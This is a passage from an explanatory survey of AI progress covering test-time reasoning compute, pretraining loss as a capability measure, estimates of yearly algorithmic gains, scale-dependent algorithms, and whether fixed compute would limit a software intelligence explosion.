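A finished model can also reach a higher level by computing for longer before it answers. Whether the extra time helps depends on the algorithm. The anytime algorithms described earlier are "interruptible", while a "contract" algorithm needs to know its time limit in advance and may have no answer before then. Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the limit each time, for example from 1 minute to 2, 4 and 8. A user who stops it just before the end of the eight-minute run has waited almost 15 minutes for the answer from the four-minute run. The wait is never more than four times as long as the run that produced the answer.

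A game program can stop searching at any time and play the best move it has found so far. Search can also replace some training. Andy Jones (2021) trained many programs for the board game Hex and found that with ten times the training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. Braun's chess network gained almost 1,600 Elo from search, and would presumably have needed an enormous amount of extra training to play that well without it.

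Language models that reason in writing are closer to contract algorithms, because a model stopped halfway has produced some of its reasoning but usually no answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known model of this kind. OpenAI's chart showed its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rising from roughly 20% to 80% as compute per question grew about a hundredfold. In the matching chart for reinforcement learning, the same proportional increase in training compute raised accuracy by about half as many points.

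Making more attempts also helps, but less. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%. Having a trained scoring model choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, but used a thousand times the compute of a single attempt.

Repeated attempts also reveal a model's limits. Brown and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek coding model real software faults to repair and counted a fault as repaired if any attempt passed the tests. The model repaired 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every fault had offered the same 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. The model must have had almost no chance on many of the unrepaired faults, where more attempts of the same kind would barely help. Snell and colleagues (2024) similarly found that extra computing let a small model beat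 one 14 times its size on mathematics questions the small model could already sometimes answer, but did little for the hardest ones.

Brown's test had an automatic check for right answers. Without one, extra attempts can make the result worse. Suppose a single attempt at a question has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If the most common answer from thousands of attempts is used, it will almost always be that wrong one.

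A single long chain of reasoning can also go wrong. Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added. In one, a model was told that a person has an apple and an orange, given probabilities about their varieties, and asked how many fruits the person has. Models that reasoned for longer were more likely to try to use the probabilities. Accuracy therefore doesn't always rise with reasoning time, so a designer would have to choose when the model should stop even if longer reasoning added no expense or delay.

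Overall, reasoning has still been a large gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from longer reasoning and how much from the training that made it useful.

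### Loss as a measure of level

Scaling laws predict loss, so their usefulness for predicting level depends on how closely the two are linked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (November 2026) proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. (The logarithm of perplexity is the loss.) He argued that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Loss is also a practical measure because it doesn't reach a ceiling the way benchmark scores do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

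Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's first major paper on scaling laws in 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limiting AI development. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

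| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also share the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. This is because loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, and much of the recent gain came afterwards.

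In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress doesn't show up in loss. He predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (35–75%, allowing for sampling error) would therefore not show up in loss. Ivanov wasn't sure this holds for the leading private models.

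The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. Part of the acceleration could come from the test, a fairly small set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Newer models train more heavily on code, so the philosopher Toby Ord and others suspected that the fall overstates general progress. Ivanov got much the same answer with web text as with code, which is some evidence against this.

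Developers could also distort the measure on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns no probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Kaplan's more mundane worry is that a developer under a loss limit could let its loss get worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Such distortion matters a good deal if loss is used to set a limit, but hardly at all if a laboratory uses it to plan its own runs.

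A more basic difficulty, which Pachocki acknowledged, is that nobody knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's test. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, that drop removed 35% of the reducible loss, which would take about 17 times the compute at Hoffmann's exponents. If it is 0.7, the drop removed 70%, which would take about 2,600 times the compute. Those exponents come from other data, so neither multiple is a serious estimate, but the gap between them shows how poorly the raw losses measure the size of the advance. The raw losses also don't separate the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms and data.

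## What better algorithms add, and why the gain depends on scale

To compare better algorithms with more compute, researchers convert the first into an amount of the second. Suppose an old training method reaches some result with compute C, and a new method reaches the same result with less. The factor by which the compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), so the new method needs

C / f(C).

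*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach's group, counts everything except the amount of compute as part of the method: the network's design, the training algorithm, and the split between parameters and data. The gain also depends on which result the two methods being compared have to match, which in most studies is either a loss or a benchmark score.

A developer can use a better algorithm to reach the same level of performance sooner or a higher level in the same time. Suppose f(C) is 10 at every scale, and the machine from the earlier example has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^22 operations takes 289 days with the old method, and the new method matches its result in 29 days. If the developer trains for the full 289 days with the new method, the resulting model is as good as one trained with 10^23 operations under the old method. Researchers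 call this larger figure the run's "effective compute", because the better algorithm has the same effect as a machine ten times as fast. At Hoffmann's exponents, the reducible loss is 30% lower than that of the 29-day model.

Sometimes only one of the two options is available. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is a large gain in speed, but distillation alone doesn't let a laboratory with a full budget surpass the best existing model. The opposite happens when the old method levels off below the target. No amount of compute then lets it catch up, so f(C) has no value, much as there is no speed-up to calculate for the 149 planning problems that old solvers never finished.

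### Estimates of the yearly gain

An early estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented published models and found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

For language, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares the published losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. It fits these results to a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more each year, at constant growth rates. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over roughly ten years, that compounds to the 22,000-fold reduction that later papers quote.

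Loss leaves out much of what has improved since, so newer estimates use benchmarks. Single benchmarks go out of date quickly because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 of them, covering 179 models, into one capability score. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. Within one generation of Meta's Llama models, the method stays the same while the compute varies, so the slope gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

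The weak point is k, because it is estimated from only twelve models in three generations. The first two generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, and the third implies 20×. With sampling error included, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) used a more direct method. For each of thirteen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he listed the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16× a year on the median line and 57× a year on an average that he weighted by judgement. Individual lines ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. His overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

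Anson Ho surveyed this work for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for the gain, counting all training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He added that his estimate might change from day to day.

The lowest recent figure, 1.57× a year, comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of these, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The figure is the combined gain from the newest recipe and text.

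| Source | Years | Result that stays fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy on photographs | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Score combining 38 benchmarks | 6× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Score combining 10 benchmarks | 16–57× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | As of 2026 | Capability in general | 10× |
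| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Score on 10 easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57× |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figure is so high partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly someone can match an existing model with less compute. This is the gain from better algorithms taken as speed. He distinguishes it from frontier progress, the gain taken as level, which is how far better algorithms raise the best results available. Catching up is easier because followers can distil a leading model or train on text that it wrote, and they know in advance that the result is possible. A forecaster can use 60× a year to estimate how soon many groups will be able to afford today's best model, but it would be a mistake to use it as the rate of frontier progress.

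The studies also leave out different kinds of compute. Scher counts the compute used to train the follower's model but not its teacher. He also uses scores from the highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is offset by extra compute for each answer. The compute figures mostly omit post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text, because companies rarely publish how much compute it uses. The 2024 study also excluded the benefits of post-training, but benchmark scores include them. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models alone improved some benchmark scores by as much as about 10× more training compute would have.

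Estimates based on the most efficient models are very sensitive to single cases. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million×, a year. Scher found a similar pair released a week apart. When he reran his analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which critics suspected of inflating his estimates, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Those two models therefore don't explain the result, but one commenter noted that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks.

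The statistical studies have a different weakness. In the 2024 study, the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good ones in any given year. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Anson Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

Training data accounts for another part of the spread. Patel and Han found that better text gave a 12× gain over the six years, while better recipes gave 3.7×. But the gain from data depends heavily on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 collection of web pages. This doesn't surprise Patel and Han, since their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for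 big models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

They say one reason they got 1.57× instead of 3× is that their experiments were small. That explanation works only if better algorithms help large models more than small ones, and most of the earlier studies assumed they don't.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach's group tried to find the 22,000× gain by running ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. In each ablation, the group replaced one component with an older version and compared how much compute the two models needed to reach the same loss.

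| Newer component | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| "Rotary" encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05× |

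These gains are modest, and together they yield less than their product. The group built a "retro" transformer with four older components. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. The group also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. For this comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

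Gundlach's group suggests an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts wouldn't suit it. Anyone who swapped only the engine would therefore overestimate its contribution to the car's progress. Likewise, the parts suit each other in both the modern transformer and the old one.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×, and 2.7× is not so far below 3.55×. Still, Patel and Han's results also suggest a shortfall. Their gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes would multiply to 44×, but 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

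Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so the group took rough figures from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only a few parts of the network handle each token), up to 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76× at small scale, which falls short of the 22,000× by a factor of roughly 290.

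### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor may lie in how the gain changes with scale. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) with the old method and b × C^(−γ) with the new one. The new method matches the old when

a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−γ),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/γ) × C^(1 − α/γ).

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's exponent is larger, its loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain keeps rising.

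Gundlach's group trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers. Increasing compute tenfold cut the LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%. By the formula, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The measured advantage also grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the gains from changes since 2017 appear roughly constant across scales.

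A simplified case shows what a rising gain does. Suppose f(C) is 10 when the old method uses 10^18 operations and 100 when it uses 10^22, and it grows smoothly in between:

f(C) = 10 × (C / 10^18)^(1/4).

The times are for the machine in the earlier example.

| Compute, old method | Gain | Compute, new method | Time, old method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10× | 10^17 | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
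| 10^20 | 32× | 3.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 days | 2.2 hours |
| 10^22 | 100× | 10^20 | 289 days | 2.9 days |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10^18 operations would underestimate its value at 10^22 by a factor of ten.

The size of the gain now also depends on whether the laboratory uses the new method to reach a higher level of performance or to reach the old level sooner. If it spends the full 10^22 operations on the new method, the old method would need about 4.6 × 10^24 operations to match the result, or some 370 years on the same machine. That is a gain of 460×, compared with 100× when the laboratory stops at the old level. The first figure is larger because it compares the methods at a larger scale, where the new method's advantage is greater. If the gain were the same at every scale, the two figures would be equal.

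Dividing the credit also becomes harder. Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method with 10^18 operations to the new method with 10^22. Measured in terms of the old method, its effective compute grows by 6.67 powers of ten. If the compute comes first, it contributes 4 of these and the new method contributes 2.67, or 40%. If the method comes first, it contributes only 1.33 at the small scale, or 20%, and the compute contributes the rest. As in the SAT experiment, each improvement makes the other more valuable, so the order matters even on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley average over the two orders would give the method 30%.

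### Where the 22,000× may have come from

Besides the move from LSTMs to transformers, the other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to add parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann's group showed that data should grow about as fast as parameters. Kaplan's advice was based on small models, and later work traced the error partly to how his group counted parameters.

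The effect of that error depends on scale. According to the formula Gundlach's group derived, the two rules do equally well near 10^19 operations. The gain from the newer rule is about 1.9× at 10^21 operations and 7× at 10^23. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards, which isn't known for many models.

The group then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

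| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, a gap the group attributes to better data, other untested innovations or errors in the exponents.

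With only 10^16 operations, the same changes give a combined gain of perhaps 20×. That is less than the 32× that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would provide over ten years. So whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware depends on how much hardware a developer has. A student with one graphics card gained far less from the new algorithms than a large company did.

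### Which old model to compare with

A gain that grows with scale can look like continuing invention. Suppose the laboratory in the simplified case adopts the new method, never changes it again, and increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Its algorithmic gain grows by 60% a year when measured against the old method, but doesn't grow when measured against the new one.

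Gundlach's group illustrates the same point with real designs. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, in which every part handles every token, the series has a constant 2× advantage, so its growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but for a developer who already uses transformers, only the second measures what better algorithms have added lately. Readers therefore need to know the reference model and the amount of compute to interpret an estimate of "3× a year".

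The figure of zero depends on the 2× being constant, and it may not be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites one study that estimates the advantage of mixture-of-experts models at 7× with 10^22 operations and another that estimates it at 20× with 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute. If so, even more of the past gain depended on scale than Gundlach's group estimates.

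Forethought also argues that the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a weak model has too few successes to learn from. Little direct evidence supports this yet, and nobody has published a curve of that gain against compute like the one for the transformer.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The group's scaling experiments took three days on eight chips. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest needed roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. Reaching the 2023 figure from there means extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph by a factor of about 65,000.

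Small errors in slope become large over that distance. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down and kept the loss at 10^16 operations as measured, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The first version of the paper extrapolated to about 10^23 operations and found a gain of more than 20,000×, which seemed to explain the whole 22,000×. The revised total of 3,360× explains much of it but matches less closely. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain under all these variations, so the split between them and everything else is more reliable than the total.

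Earlier evidence on exponents is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but several other studies found that exponents changed little between designs or training algorithms. In 2024, Ho and Besiroglu's group tested some 90 versions of their formula. Versions with varying exponents fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so the group could hardly tell from the data whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose benefits grew with scale.

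The experiments also didn't vary the training data or test any innovations from after 2023. A critic listed more than a dozen untested newer techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. A co-author replied, fairly, that the aim was to explain an estimate for 2012–2023, but the results therefore can't show that algorithmic progress has been slow since then. Anson Ho notes that capabilities rose over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that rise, which he thinks is probably explained by better data.

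There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range the group measured, but the size of that advantage at the scale of today's leading models is closer to a guess.

### Systems work, data and algorithms

Even a correct total would mix very different kinds of gains. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts them to see which could keep compounding. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, have yielded a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or around 30% a year. Better data has clearly helped, since companies spend billions of dollars on it, but he doesn't estimate how much. He treats techniques for handling longer texts separately, along with changes such as reinforcement learning that add abilities more than they save compute.

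The remaining group is systems work, which fits a program to particular machines, as FlashAttention does. Byrnes argues that it can't keep delivering tenfold gains every few years, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit.

Byrnes suspects that some higher estimates, such as the 2025 guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year, count systems work twice. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, then returns to 60% after better programming. An engineer could fairly call the recovery a 1.5× improvement in software. But if the company also counts all its new chips at 60% utilisation as growth in compute, it counts the same 1.5× twice. The same can happen when a new chip supports shorter numbers and programmers find a way to train with them. Byrnes admits that he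 has never trained a language model and may have misread Amodei, and one commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average since 2018.

An earlier version of the essay put the contribution of systems work at up to 20×. A reader objected that utilisation in large training runs has barely moved:

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
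| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. Byrnes accepted the point and rewrote the section. He now applies the 20× only to tuning a hasty first program on unchanged hardware, and says perhaps 3× would still be available some months later.

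Keeping 32,000 fast chips as busy as one slow chip takes a great deal of programming, and without it utilisation would have collapsed, so the table isn't evidence that systems work achieved little. The benefit appears as growth in compute, which already includes utilisation. An estimate of f(C) that starts from the operations actually performed therefore correctly leaves systems work out, although the growth in compute isn't due to the chips alone. Leaving it out also fits the NanoGPT speedrun, where nearly all the gain came from needing fewer operations.

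Separating the effects of data from those of algorithms is harder. The same reader compared three families of models on a test of everyday reasoning and found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The reader saw this as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as many books, presumably thanks to Google's scanning project. Either explanation fits, and both undermine the assumption that a model's date indicates how good its method is.

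Byrnes tested his scheme against the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. He suggested 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from systems work and 8× from data, which multiply to 600×. Only the hardware factor rests on a measured trend. He chose the others to see whether plausible values could produce the total, and quite different values would also reach 600×.

### Methods that suit the chips

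All these divisions treat the algorithm and the machine as separate choices. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, that the two are often linked. A research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if another idea is better in principle. Her main example was deep learning, whose central methods existed by the end of the 1980s but became dominant only after researchers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games.

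The transformer may be another winner of this lottery. During training, an LSTM has to finish with one token before it can start on the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. That suits a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits working side by side. The compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it misses this advantage. On a given machine, the gain in training time is

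f(C) × (utilisation with the new method ÷ utilisation with the old one).

If a transformer needs 29 times fewer operations than an LSTM and runs at 40% utilisation while the LSTM runs at 10%, it finishes 116 times faster (29 × 4). (The utilisation figures are invented for the example.) On a machine with one very fast processor, the difference in utilisation might disappear, and the transformer would be 29 times faster.

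Once a method becomes dominant, chip designers start building for it. For example, NVIDIA's B300 computes exponentials faster, which helps the transformer's attention step but would do little for a method that rarely uses them. Byrnes suspects that chips since 2019 have become better suited to transformers in other ways that peak FLOP/s per dollar doesn't fully capture. Anyone who estimates software progress by dividing the total gain by the improvement in peak speed would count such a change as better software.

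Researchers' effort follows the hardware too. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach's group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and says better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers also long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, was unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good as the usual choice. Some of the transformer's measured advantage in operations may therefore come from the work researchers put into it because it ran well on the available chips. Gundlach's experiments can't show how much, since they compare the two designs after years of unequal tuning.

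## How hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms

Faster machines help researchers find better algorithms because tuning a method takes experiments, which require compute. This is the last of Brundage's four links.

AI companies now put most of their research compute into the search for better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked elsewhere. Epoch AI found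 some sign of this at MiniMax but none at Z.ai.

### Why experiments need so much compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a network or a training method will help, and most changes don't. Leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One run often isn't enough to tell whether a change helps, because two runs of the same program with different random starting values end at slightly different losses. That difference can hide a gain of half a percent or create a false one. When METR checked improvements that AI agents had found in the speedrun, it ran each one more than 40 times.

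Gains that appear only at large scale take the most compute to find. Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain is 0.5 at 10^18 operations, so it needs twice as much compute as the old method to reach the same performance, and the gain grows with the fourth root of compute. The methods are equal at 1.6 × 10^19 operations, and at 10^22 the new one is five times as efficient. A researcher who tests only at 10^18 will reject it. A test at 10^22 would reveal the gain, but it uses as much compute as 10,000 runs at 10^18.

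Researchers can save compute by testing at several small sizes and extrapolating. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But extrapolating that far is risky, as Gundlach's group found. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate about how fast software can improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that nobody has enough data to settle the question.

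### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. For AI research, the usual choice is

F = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

F is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all as multiples of today's levels. The weight w sets how much compute matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^w × L^(1−w).

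Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour grows 100-fold. If σ is 1, progress becomes √100 = 10 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.

Even with unlimited labour, F could only reach 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100× labour | Maximum pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× |
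| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | No maximum |
| 2 | 30× | No maximum |

With equal weights, 100 times the compute with the same researchers also speeds up progress by 10× at an elasticity of 1 and 1.98× at 0.5. If the elasticity is low, faster machines help the search very little unless there are also more ideas to test on them. Multiplying both inputs by 100 makes progress 100 times as fast at any elasticity. At 0.5, nearly all of that gain requires increasing both inputs, so dividing the credit between them is even more arbitrary than it was for the SAT solvers.

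Equal weights for compute and labour are an assumption made for convenience. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. If compute's weight, w, is two-thirds and the amount of compute is fixed, 100 times the labour raises research output 4.6× at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and 1.5× at 0.5.

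### Whether fixed compute would hold back software

How easily research labour can substitute for computing power matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because research labour could then grow enormously while the number of chips stayed about the same. Some researchers expect that progress would keep accelerating from software alone, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

Writers at Epoch AI objected that limited compute would soon hold back algorithmic progress. They suggested that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research might be similar to the 0.7 found in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added.

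Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that the factory figure applies. Studies of this kind typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while the scenario involves changes of many powers of ten. The studies also look at the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster.

Its most important reply is that researchers need to run a certain number of experiments, rather than perform a certain number of computing operations. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Abundant labour could also get more out of each experiment by finding bugs beforehand, choosing more informative tests and stopping hopeless runs early.

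One objection is that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient algorithms then wouldn't allow more of these experiments if the biggest runs stay as large as the chips allow. Forethought replies that the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

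That is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but total compute was still growing throughout that decade. Eth and Davidson suggest this may matter because each increase in hardware let researchers work at a scale where nobody had looked for algorithms before, so they may have kept finding easy improvements. With fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out. If they are right, faster machines help the search both by allowing more tests and by making new kinds of algorithm worth finding.

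Even with an elasticity of 1, which sets no maximum, software progress on fixed hardware might not explode, because new ideas get harder to find. Researchers summarise this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and AI supplies all the effort. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. But if compute has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, extra labour counts for only a third as much, which cuts those values to between 0.4 and 0.6. Eth and Davidson adjust less for fixed hardware, lowering their range from 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2.

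Forethought guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. These figures are judgements, and the one serious attempt to measure the elasticity didn't narrow them down.

### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of this increase implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

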